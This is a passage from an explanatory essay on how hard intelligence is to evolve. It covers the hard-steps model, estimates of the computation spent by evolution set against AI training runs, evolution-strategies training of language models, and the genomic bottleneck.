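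Shulman and Bostrom also describe some extreme consequences of the self-indication assumption. Even if other evidence made the one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ hypothesis a trillion trillion times as likely as the easy one, someone who accepts the assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is easy. And anyone who gives the slightest probability to there being infinitely many observers like us must become certain that there are. The assumption doesn't favour the easiest imaginable evolution of intelligence, though. If intelligence usually appeared quickly, few observers would find, as we do, that it took about 4.5 billion years, and an older civilisation might have settled the Earth before us.

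People who accept these consequences have a strong reason to think that intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, almost regardless of what the fossils show. Everyone else needs evidence from the Earth's history that the selection effect does not guarantee. Shulman and Bostrom find such evidence in the timing of evolutionary steps and in the evolution of clever animals in separate lineages.

### Hard steps and the time left

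The physicist Brandon Carter introduced the argument about timing in 1983. The Sun will burn steadily for about ten billion years, and people appeared about halfway through. Carter saw no reason for the time intelligence typically takes to evolve to be close to the lifetime of a star. If it were much shorter, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth, so he concluded that it is probably much longer. If so, intelligence never appears on most planets, and where it does appear, it must do so before its star stops burning steadily.

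To explain why it takes so long, Carter proposed that evolution has to pass through a few hard steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he defines a hard step as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time". In the simplest model, each step has a small, constant chance per year of happening once the previous one has happened. The probability that all n steps have happened by time t is then proportional to tⁿ. Among the few planets that complete them within the habitable period T, the share that have finished by time t is (t/T)ⁿ. As Watson (2025) explains in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, the average time of step m on these lucky planets is

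mT/(n + 1).

If four steps occur in a habitable period of 5.7 billion years, they fall on average at about 1.1, 2.3, 3.4 and 4.6 billion years, leaving about 1.1 billion years at the end.

The even spacing does not depend on how hard each step is. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson illustrated this by imagining someone with one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about successful attempts. In one of these, the sorted times were 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks stand out, but the other three took about the same time. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would look like these three, because any attempt in which a hard lock took much longer would have failed.

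Carter's original figure for the habitable period fits a single hard step best. More recent studies suggest that the brightening Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in roughly another billion years, so people appeared about four-fifths of the way through the habitable period. That fits four hard steps, though the model allows for considerable variation. If there were seven, 0.8⁷, or 21%, of successful planets would have finished as early as the Earth did, compared with about two in ten billion if there were a hundred.

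So human intelligence did not need hundreds of extremely unlikely steps. It may still have needed a few, and we can't tell from their timing how unlikely they were. Four steps that each had one chance in 10²⁵⁰ would together have one chance in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, but on planets where all four happened, they would be spaced just like four much likelier steps.

Timing provides more evidence about the recent past. If there were four hard steps and the last one produced people, the other three could have happened at any point in the preceding 4.5 billion years. The chance that one of them happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about 3 × 6/4,500, or 0.4%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that this period contained at most one hard step.

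### Were there any hard steps?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps, meaning highly improbable ones, on the way to human intelligence. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex (eukaryotic) cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which earlier writers took as a sign that it was improbable.

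An evolutionary step can also look unique because a successful group of organisms occupied all the available space, so that later attempts failed, or changed the planet so that nothing could start the same way again. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for example, destroyed the chemical conditions in which life began. Other attempts may also have succeeded and then died out without leaving recognisable fossils. Biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired their photosynthetic parts from bacteria only once, more than a billion years ago, until they discovered that a group of amoebas had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would probably not know they had existed.

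Mills and colleagues also have a different explanation for our late arrival. People cannot live permanently in air with less than about 53–59% of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere seems to have reached that level reliably only 400 to 420 million years ago. The Earth has therefore been fit for people for only about 9% of its history. Carter had found it hard to think of anything that could have delayed us, but a geologist can easily suggest causes such as this late rise in oxygen.

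Hanson replies in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that this leaves the spacing unexplained. The major steps are spread roughly evenly through the Earth's history, and the typical gap between them is about as long as the time the Earth has left. He thinks this would be "a remarkable coincidence" without hard steps. Mills and colleagues accept that the gaps are fairly even, averaging 0.84 billion years and differing by a factor of no more than two or three. But the even spacing is weaker evidence for hard steps than it seems, because researchers choose the candidate steps partly for being evenly spaced. Watson, for instance, sets aside several early transitions because the model does not allow hard steps to cluster.

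Watson's own version combines the two accounts. Photosynthesis took about half a billion years to fill the air with oxygen, and complex cells took more than a billion to transform the planet. If no further hard step could happen during such delays, which add up to Δ, the average time of the last step becomes

(nT + Δ)/(n + 1).

If T is 5.7 billion years and Δ is 1.5 billion, this gives 4.3 billion years for two steps and 4.65 billion for three. People appeared at about 4.56 billion years, so the best fit falls from four steps to two or three, including the step that produced us.

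Astronomers may be able to settle part of this dispute. If Mills and colleagues are right, many Earth-like planets of sufficient age should have oxygen-rich air. Watson predicts that we will almost certainly find no planets with the signature of a living world like ours. But much of the dispute concerns steps such as photosynthesis and complex cells, which a computer doesn't need. The relevant question for AI is how hard it was to get from the first nervous systems to human brains.

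### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Observers are bound to find intelligence in their own ancestry but not elsewhere, so clever animals outside our line of descent, such as the octopuses and crows Moravec cites, are good evidence. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago, and with elephants about 100 million. All three groups later developed complex learning, memory and tool use. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube.

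If getting from a worm's nervous system to abilities like these took a one-in-a-million accident, a randomly chosen civilisation would almost never share its planet with several lineages that had evolved them independently. The evidence therefore counts strongly against a very hard step in that stretch of evolution, even under the self-sampling assumption alone.

Convergent evolution is weaker evidence about traits the animals inherited from a common ancestor. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, and the worm-like ancestor may have had some lucky feature that later brains depended on. Eyes, similarly, evolved separately in many groups, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had.

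We also don't know whether an octopus's kind of intelligence could develop into ours. Shulman and Bostrom compare it to a chess program, which can beat any human player but can't easily be extended to other tasks. In his talk, Shulman leaves three possibilities open. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to reach from the wormlike ancestor, that ancestor's brain may have been unusually easy to extend, or there may be a hard step between animals such as crows and us.

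The first species to reach human-level thought may prevent others from following, so the fact that no other lineage has reached it may not show that the last step was hard. People have driven many large animals to extinction and may have done the same to the Neanderthals. If civilisations usually prevent others from arising, they will usually find themselves alone, however easy the step was.

Watson still counts the human step as unlikely, because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. Oxygen can't explain most of that wait. But a step that takes 500 million years on average is easy by Carter's definition, since the Earth is habitable for more than ten times as long. Mills and colleagues add that almost every ability behind human technology, including tool use, social learning and communication, exists to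 some degree in other animals. This makes a gradual route to human thought more plausible, but the combination of many small differences could still have been improbable. The timing argument leaves room for one hard step since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, which would be enough to make human intelligence extremely rare.

### Lineages without brains

The Space Review recounts that some of the greatest evolutionary biologists of the 20th century dismissed the prospect of humanlike intelligence beyond the Earth. A common objection is that selection for fitness has acted on the ancestors of oaks for exactly as long as on ours, yet oaks have no neurons. There are more than 500,000 species of land plants and only about 7,000 of mammals. Since the objective was the same in every lineage, it cannot explain why only a few became intelligent.

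The usual explanation is that brains use a lot of energy, so they benefit an organism overall only in some ways of life. An oak that could recognise a caterpillar, for example, still could not move away from it. So a single objective produces intelligence only where the environment makes intelligence worthwhile.

Silver and colleagues can accept this, because they never said that reward was enough in every environment. TechTalks' *DeepMind scientists* (2021) quotes their description of general intelligence as "maximising a singular reward in a single, complex environment". They also count an agent's body as part of its environment, so an oak and a squirrel in the same wood have very different environments, and memory is of much use only in the squirrel's.

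This answer risks being circular. If a rich environment is defined as one in which pursuing a reward leads to intelligence, no lineage could count against the claim, because a lineage without intelligence, such as the oak's, would only show that its environment was not rich.

Herbert Roitblat, an AI researcher, makes a broader charge of this kind in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021). He argues that Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then use reward maximisation to explain intelligence. He compares them to the Molière character who says opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. This is too harsh on the hypothesis as a whole, which is also about particular abilities, such as language. Bacteria reproduce extremely well without language, so it is a substantive claim that some simple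 rewards require it. But the claim is only as clear as the description of the circumstances in which they do.

One way to avoid circularity is to define richness without mentioning intelligence. The big world hypothesis that Sutton and Javed described to Sequoia Capital does this, but it doesn't distinguish oaks from squirrels, because the world is vastly more complex than either. The McGill course slides on the paper by Silver and colleagues have a similar weakness, because they list the natural world as rich enough, and bacteria live there too. The slides list most of the environments in reinforcement-learning research as "definitely NOT rich enough".

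A more useful definition of a rich environment would compare the best scores an agent could achieve with and without some ability, such as remembering places, given a particular body, reward and world. The environment is rich with respect to memory if the score with memory is clearly higher, even after subtracting any reward lost by having it. A squirrel that buries nuts would gain a lot from remembering where they are, but an oak would gain nothing. Sorg and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they varied how many steps ahead a simulated bird could plan.

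This definition isn't circular, because we can compare the scores without knowing whether intelligence will evolve. But it makes part of the hypothesis true by definition. For example, if no agent without memory can get the highest reward in a world, then getting that reward requires memory. We still don't know how many worlds and simple rewards are like this, or whether a learner would find the abilities that increase its reward.

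The brainless lineages are not clear evidence on either question. Oaks may lack brains because a brain would never be a net benefit to an oak, or because no series of small, useful changes leads from an oak to one with a brain. Roitblat illustrates the second possibility with a mouse in a cave. Sonar might be very useful there, but the mouse will not learn it, and even over millions of years its descendants might solve the problem in some other way, because selection can only act on the variants that appear.

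A good account of richness should use facts about how lineages live to predict which ones became intelligent. Lifespan is one candidate, since animals need time to benefit from what they learn. Elephants fit this pattern well, but most octopuses live for only a year or two. Anyone who wants to evolve intelligence in a simulation needs a better predictor, because they have to choose the world before seeing what evolves in it.

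## How large evolution's search was

Shulman and Bostrom tried to work out how much computing power it would take to evolve intelligence in a simulation by repeating evolution's search. Researchers measure the total amount of computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and computing speed in FLOP per second.

### Counting neurons

The estimate starts with the first nervous systems, less than a billion years ago, on the assumption that the insights engineers need are in the structure of brains. It leaves out the much longer period in which cells evolved their chemistry. Baum (2004), whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, thinks some of that earlier evolution matters too, because it organised genomes in a way that made later search more effective.

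In an evolutionary search, testing the candidates usually takes most of the computation. To test a brain, a program would plausibly have to simulate how it develops, learns and thinks, so Shulman and Bostrom count neurons instead of animals. The world contains about 10¹⁹ insects. They assume that each has 10⁵ neurons, as a fruit fly does, which gives a total of 10²⁴. This is deliberately high, because most smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons. They then multiply by ten to cover birds, mammals, small crustaceans and all other animals, for a total of 10²⁵. Humans had less than a ten-millionth of these neurons before agriculture, when there were fewer than 10⁷ people with under 10¹¹ neurons each.

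The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail required, which nobody knows. Multiplying the computation per neuron per second by the world's 10²⁵ neurons gives the computation for one second of the world's brain activity. A computer would have to run 10⁹ times faster than real time to replay a billion years in one year.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP per second for each neuron | Speed needed (FLOP per second) | Total (FLOP) |
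| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract, treating many neurons as one system | 1–10 | 10³⁴–10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ – 3 × 10⁴² |
| Extremely simple | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Electrically realistic (Hodgkin–Huxley) | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Detailed, with each neuron in many parts | 10⁹–10¹⁰ | 10⁴³–10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ – 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Each total is the speed multiplied by the 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year. The choice of one year doesn't affect the totals, since a computer running at a tenth of the speed would do the same amount of work in ten years.

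Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second. The top matches the table, but the bottom is a thousand times lower than their inputs imply. To get 10³¹, simulating each neuron would have to take only a thousandth of an operation per second, so the figure is probably an error.

Correcting the lower figure strengthens their conclusion. When they wrote, the world's fastest computer, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and ordinary computers had been getting ten times faster about every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would bring the fastest computer to about 10³¹ FLOP per second, which just about reaches the published lower figure but is a thousand times too slow for the corrected one.

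These numbers are tiny compared with the number of possible genomes. Baum very roughly estimates that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. A human genome has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so the number of possible genomes of that length has about 1.8 billion digits. Evolution therefore can't have produced human beings by trying genomes at random. It must have followed a route on which many small changes were useful by themselves, and an engineer who knew of a similar route might need far fewer than 10⁴¹ operations.

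### Cotra's evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate with different animals in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to forecast when people could afford to train a "transformative" AI model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared the computation this training might need with several biological quantities, which she called anchors. The largest was the computation performed by all animal brains since the first neurons.

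She assumed that the typical animal in this history was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm. *C. elegans*, the best-studied species, has about 7,500 connections between its neurons, so she allowed each worm 10⁴ FLOP per second. With about 10²¹ such animals alive at any time, over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

By her figures, today's seven billion people, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, compute almost as much as all the nematodes. But the population was far smaller for nearly all of human history, so people add little to the total.

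Cotra's result and the corrected lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range both work out to about 10²⁵ operations for each second of evolution. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because both figures assume that a simple, abstract simulation of a neuron captures what matters about it. If a program had to reproduce a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, Shulman and Bostrom's total would be about a million times higher.

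Cotra thought that training a transformative model would probably take less computation than this. She gave the evolution anchor a probability of about 10% and needing even more computation another 10%, which left 80% for needing less. One of her reasons was AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II. Its training took about 10²³ FLOP, which the world's animal brains would have performed in about a hundredth of a second. If engineers' methods were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons. Its performance is good evidence that engineers can produce a particular skill with far less computation than evolution could, but weaker evidence about general intelligence, because AlphaStar plays only one game and people designed its learning methods.

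### Later estimates

Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft from 2023, collected criticisms of Cotra's figure and the numbers that would replace it:

| What the estimate counts | FLOP |
| --- | --- |
| The Earth's energy, converted as efficiently as a human body does it | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| The Earth's energy, converted as efficiently as a human brain does it | 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
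| All brain activity (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |
| The Earth's energy, starting from the physical limit on computing | 10⁴⁵ |
| All brain activity, corrected for luck | up to 10⁴⁷ |
| Every atom in living things and their surroundings | 10⁶⁰ |

The estimates based on energy begin with an idea from the forecaster Ege Erdil. Physics sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit, called Landauer's limit. The Earth's energy budget of about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year could in theory power about 10⁴⁷ erasures. Erdil reduced this by about 11 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), because each operation probably takes hundreds of erasures, real systems use far more energy than the limit, and most of the energy doesn't contribute to evolution. That leaves 10³⁶ operations a year, or 10⁴⁵ in a billion years.

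Ahuja and Schmidt thought this was still too generous, and replaced the physical limit with the efficiency of human bodies and brains. They describe the results as upper bounds, although both are below Cotra's estimate. The conflict is minor, since the inputs are uncertain by much more than a factor of five.

The correction for luck follows from the observation selection effect. Earth's history shows only how much search one successful attempt took. If one planet in a million succeeds, someone who repeats the process should expect to need about a million attempts. Erdil thought the correction was probably no larger than a factor of a million. He also argued that it might be unnecessary, because the abilities that matter for general intelligence seem to have evolved within the last ten million years, which is probably too short to contain a hard step.

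The figure of 10⁶⁰ operations comes from a blogger called Meandering Moose, who argued that brains were only part of what evolution needed. The blogger took 10¹⁰ people with 10²⁸ atoms each, multiplied by a million to include other life and the environment, and allowed one operation per atom per second for 10¹⁶ seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt object that the factor of a million is arbitrary and that one operation is almost certainly too few to simulate an atom. They also doubt that every atom in a human body mattered for the development of intelligence.

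### The world that came free

Meandering Moose was right that counting neurons leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment. A fox chasing a hare needs ground to run on, and the hare has to be able to turn. In nature, the physical world provides all this "for free", as Shulman and Bostrom put it, but a programmer has to simulate every part of it.

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, raised this problem and suggested using existing simulations as a guide to the computation required. A computer that runs the video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, and one that simulated the Earth's atmosphere could do about 4 × 10¹³. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running such machines throughout evolution would take about 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP respectively, which are negligible compared with 10⁴¹.

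But a machine that runs Minecraft for one player can't also provide a world for 10²¹ worms. If each worm needed as much simulation as one player, the total would be

5 × 10¹¹ × 10²¹ × 10¹⁶ = 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP,

or fifty million times the cost of the worms' brains. The true figure could be far lower, since a worm needs a simpler world than a player does and many worms can share one. The example does show that the environment could cost either almost nothing or nearly everything, depending on how detailed it has to be.

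Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours trying to find the crudest world in which natural selection might still produce intelligence, and made little progress. They also realised that an answer would be a guess about what a different process could do, rather than an estimate of what evolution did.

### What an engineer could save

A copy of evolution would also include a lot of work that an engineer doesn't need. Shulman and Bostrom give several examples:

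- **Chemistry.** Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to evolve the molecules that supply cells with energy.
- **Immunity.** Parasites and immune systems keep evolving to overcome each other, which uses up selection without making any animal cleverer.
- **Lethal mutations.** Mutations that have always killed their carriers keep appearing. A program could record them and stop trying them, and it could also use the fact that similar mutations often have similar effects.
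- **Local optima.** A population can get stuck with a design that every small change makes worse, even though a much better design exists. An engineer can notice this and encourage bolder changes, or provide a series of intelligence tests that get harder gradually.

Cotra adds that populations in nature are as large as their food supply allows, which is probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Natural fitness is also a noisy measure of an ability such as intelligence, since a clever animal can still drown. An artificial test could measure the ability much more directly.

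Each of these could save a great deal, but Shulman and Bostrom could find no basis for estimating how much. "For aught we know", they write, the savings could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Applied to the totals calculated above, these three possibilities give very different answers:

| Total before savings | After saving 5 orders | After saving 10 orders | After saving 25 orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
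| 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP | 3 × 10³⁶ | 3 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| 4 × 10⁵¹ FLOP | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 4 × 10⁴¹ | 4 × 10²⁶ |

The K computer could have performed 3 × 10¹⁶ operations in three seconds. Assuming the same low amount of computation per neuron, that many operations would simulate less than four days of activity in one human brain, which can't be enough to evolve such a brain and test it. A saving of 25 orders of magnitude therefore makes sense only if the original total was much higher. In that case, it would bring the search within reach of existing computers. A saving of five orders of magnitude would leave the search far beyond their reach, whether or not the original total was higher.

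It is hard to estimate how much of evolution's search was needed to produce human intelligence, because evolution has produced it only once, with all the apparent waste included. Nobody can rerun the history without parasites, or with smaller populations, to see whether intelligence would still have evolved. Some of the apparent waste may have been useful. For example, a population that had never drifted through neutral changes might not have reached designs that later turned out to be valuable.

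### Training runs in 2026

Training current AI systems takes far less computation than any of these estimates for evolution. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Some of these models set new performance records. The figure covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to a forum thread about the disclosure (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). A commenter in the thread points out that "most" allows for some larger models.

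Cotra's figure for evolution is 10¹⁵ times as large. Reward is only part of how these models learn, so this difference does not show that a reward and a good learning algorithm have replaced nearly all of evolution's search. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a second stage, which teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Pretraining comes first, and its score measures how well the model can compress the information in text.

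People wrote most of that text, using brains that evolution had already produced. A model can learn from the facts, arguments, proofs and plans they recorded without having to discover them. The 10²⁶ operations don't include the evolution that produced the writers or the work the writers did to find things out, so the figure doesn't show that 10²⁶ operations would be enough to make the same discoveries without the text.

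Reward still contributes a lot. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining score, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. OpenAI's o3 did worse than GPT-4.5 on the pretraining measure, yet scored 149 on the index, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5. Kaplan uses these cases to show how much reinforcement learning can add without any improvement in pretraining. But all five models had already learned from text, so the results don't show what reward could achieve alone. A system that became generally intelligent without imitating people would be much better evidence, and Silver's company is trying to build one.

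Training looks closer to a human lifetime than to evolution in the amount of computation it uses. Cotra estimated that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 32 years. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is a hundred times larger, but still a million billion times smaller than her estimate for evolution. This fits Byrnes's comparison, in which training corresponds to learning during a lifetime and the engineers' work takes the place of evolution.

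### Searching without a slope

A better search method can also reduce the computation needed. Nearly all modern neural networks learn by gradient descent. In pretraining, for example, a program calculates the network's error from its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Because every step of that calculation is known, the program can work backwards to find how a small change to each parameter would affect the error. It then changes all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

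Natural selection has no such calculation to work backwards through. It depends on variants that appear by chance and on how well they do. The engineering methods that most resemble this are evolution strategies, which score randomly changed copies of a system and move the original towards the changes that did well. The standard estimate of the best direction is

(1/σ) E[F(θ + σε) ε].

Here θ is the list of parameters, F is the score, ε is a list of random numbers with one for each parameter, σ sets the size of the changes, and E means the average over many trials.

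Suppose a system has one parameter and a score of 10, which rises by 3 for each unit added to the parameter. For simplicity, let ε be either +1 or −1, and let σ be 0.1. The two possible trials change the parameter by σε and score 10.3 and 9.7. Multiplying each score by its ε and averaging gives (10.3 − 9.7)/2 = 0.3. Dividing by σ gives 3, so the method has found the slope from the scores alone.

It becomes much harder with more parameters, because every parameter changes at once and each trial still produces only one score. If the slopes are g₁, g₂ and so on up to g_d, then a trial's estimate for the first parameter, after subtracting the original score, is

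ε₁(g₁ε₁ + g₂ε₂ + … + g_dε_d) = g₁ + ε₁(g₂ε₂ + … + g_dε_d).

The first term on the right is the correct answer. The rest is noise from the other parameters, which averages out only over many trials. The squared errors for all d parameters add up to d − 1 times the squared length of the true gradient. Averaging N trials divides this by N, so the ratio of noise to signal is about d/N. A system with a thousand parameters therefore needs about a thousand trials to bring the noise down to the size of the signal, and one with a billion parameters needs about a billion. Gradient descent computes all the slopes at once, using about as much computation as running the system a few times.

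This advantage depends on being able to calculate the slope, and a robot's program can't calculate it through a physical event such as a fall. Reinforcement learning usually deals with this by trying random actions instead of random parameters. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites a theoretical analysis by Vemula and colleagues comparing the two approaches. In that analysis, the amount of exploration needed grows with the square of the number of parameters when parameters are varied. When actions are varied, it doesn't depend on the number of parameters, but it grows with the fourth power of the time until the reward arrives, so doubling that time multiplies it by 16. Scoring whole lives, as natural selection does, can therefore be a reasonable method when rewards come very late and there aren't many parameters.

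### Evolution strategies for language models

Evolution strategies date from the 1960s, but Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI were the first to use them at the scale of deep learning, in 2017. As Qiu and colleagues recount, the method performed about as well as reinforcement learning in games and simulated control tasks. It was easy to divide among many computers and worked well even when rewards came late. But Salimans's team and later groups used 10,000 or more trial copies for each update, on networks with at most a few million parameters. Because language models have billions of parameters, most researchers assumed the method would be hopeless for them.

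Qiu and colleagues found that it wasn't. They took language models that had already been through pretraining and trained them on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950, as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. For each update, they made only 30 randomly changed copies of the model, compared the copies' scores, and added up the changes in proportion to how well each copy had done. They compared the results with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning methods. These are the percentages of puzzles solved by some of the models:

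| Model | Before this training | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The comparison doesn't seem to favour evolution strategies unfairly, since the researchers tuned the reinforcement-learning methods separately for each model but used the same settings for evolution strategies throughout. However, it covers only one kind of puzzle.

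Thirty trials seem far too few, given that the noise should be hundreds of millions of times larger than the signal. A likely explanation is that the calculation counts errors in every parameter, whether or not they matter. In a model that has already learned a lot, most random changes may barely affect how it solves a puzzle, so they would do little harm, like neutral mutations. If so, the small number of trials depends on the pretraining, and doesn't suggest that thirty copies would be enough to build such a model from scratch.

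*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, a method that reduces the computation each trial needs. A language model stores most of its parameters in large tables, or matrices. Changing every entry of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix independently takes about 16.8 million random numbers. In its simplest form, EGGROLL draws one random number for each row and one for each column, 8,192 in all, and changes each entry by the product of its row's and column's numbers. With many copies of a billion-parameter model, this made training a hundred times faster, reaching up to 91% of the speed of running the model without training it.

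EGGROLL was competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks. It could also pretrain a language model that uses only whole numbers, which are awkward for gradient descent because they can't change by tiny amounts. This pretraining was closer to starting from nothing than the Countdown experiments were, but the model was still learning from text.

Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that such simple random changes make the estimates only slightly worse, even though the entries of the matrix no longer vary independently. Treating the score as linear near the current parameters, they found that the variance rises by only 0.098% for matrices 4,096 wide, and by less for wider ones. They also halved the number of trials needed for each random change by testing it in one direction instead of both. In fourteen experiments, all starting from pretrained models with up to 14 billion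 parameters, their version did significantly better than EGGROLL in eleven and significantly worse in none, given the same computing time.

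## What evolution built in before learning began

A zebra can run after its mother within minutes of being born. It has had almost no experience by then, so it can't have learned to run by trial and error. This is the usual objection to treating animals as a precedent for learning from reward alone. Animals do learn from rewards, but they start with brains that can already do a great deal, so their success doesn't show how far a learner would get if it started with only a reward.

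Silver and colleagues accept that some knowledge has to be innate, such as a newborn gazelle's knowledge of lions. It comes before experience and "therefore cannot be acquired from experience". They also think innate knowledge is limited, because an agent has finite capacity and useful prior knowledge is hard to construct. What else the agent needs to know depends on the environment it ends up in. An early human born in the Arctic would need to know about polar bears and building with ice, while one born in Africa would need to know about lions and building with mud.

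The neuroscientist Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that most animal behaviour comes from the genome. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. His best example, which separates inheritance from upbringing, is the burrowing of deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows of very different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by mothers of another species still grow up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

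Zador compares two imaginary species. One performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while the other starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. If the adults perform equally well, the first species has the advantage, because more of its young survive the month and they can breed sooner. Learning is more useful when the world varies too much for a fixed answer, as with the locations of a gazelle's waterholes.

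He also calls humans an outlier, because we spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. His case is therefore stronger for spiders and mice than for humans, whose intelligence the argument from evolution is meant to explain.

### How much a genome can hold

The size of the human genome limits how much a baby can inherit through DNA. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes.

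The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections between them, called synapses. Recording where one connection leads means picking out one neuron from 10¹¹, which takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. By Zador's calculation, a list of all the connections would take

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

A list of the brain's connections would take up about 460 terabytes, even without recording how strong each connection is. That is about 600,000 times more than the genome could hold, even if it had nothing else to specify.

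The genomes of very simple animals are large enough to specify every connection between their neurons. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A table showing which of them connect to which needs about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome holds about 200 million.

Zador calls the mismatch in larger animals the genomic bottleneck. Everything selection has built up in a lineage must pass through a genome far smaller than a description of the brain, so the genome can contain only rules for making the connections. Zador suspects that this is an advantage, because compact rules are more likely than long lists of details to work in new situations. He points out that genomes could have been larger, since the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times the size of ours. This is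 weak evidence, because a genome 40 times as large as ours would still be about 15,000 times too small to list the brain's connections, and extra DNA need not do anything useful.

### Building a network from a small genome

Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested whether a small set of rules could produce a network that works before it has learned anything. They used two artificial neural networks. The p-network (for "phenotype") does a task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and the g-network represents the genome. Each neuron in the p-network has a label made of ones and zeros, loosely modelled on the marker molecules on real neurons. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces the whole p-network.

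The researchers briefly trained the p-network on its task. They then adjusted the g-network to reproduce the improved connections as closely as possible, and used it to generate a new p-network for the next round. After 500 rounds with the digits, they tested a newly generated p-network without training it. They did much the same with small colour photographs. On both tasks, a network with random connections would be right 10% of the time.

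| Task | How many times smaller the g-network was | Correct before any training | Correct after ordinary training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 322 | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | 92 | 76% | 89% |

The method also worked for reinforcement learning. In the video game BeamRider, a p-network with 3.3 million parameters played nearly as well before any training as a trained network did, even when the g-network was about 3,500 times smaller. For a simulated cheetah, the researchers mainly used a g-network about a fifth of the size of the p-network, and the cheetah ran well on its first attempt.

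The cheetah results give some support to Zador's suspicion that the bottleneck helps. Networks trained in the ordinary way often learned odd ways of moving forward, such as tumbling or sliding upside down, while the compressed networks ran normally. When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, the compressed networks adapted much faster than the others, which first had to unlearn those movements.

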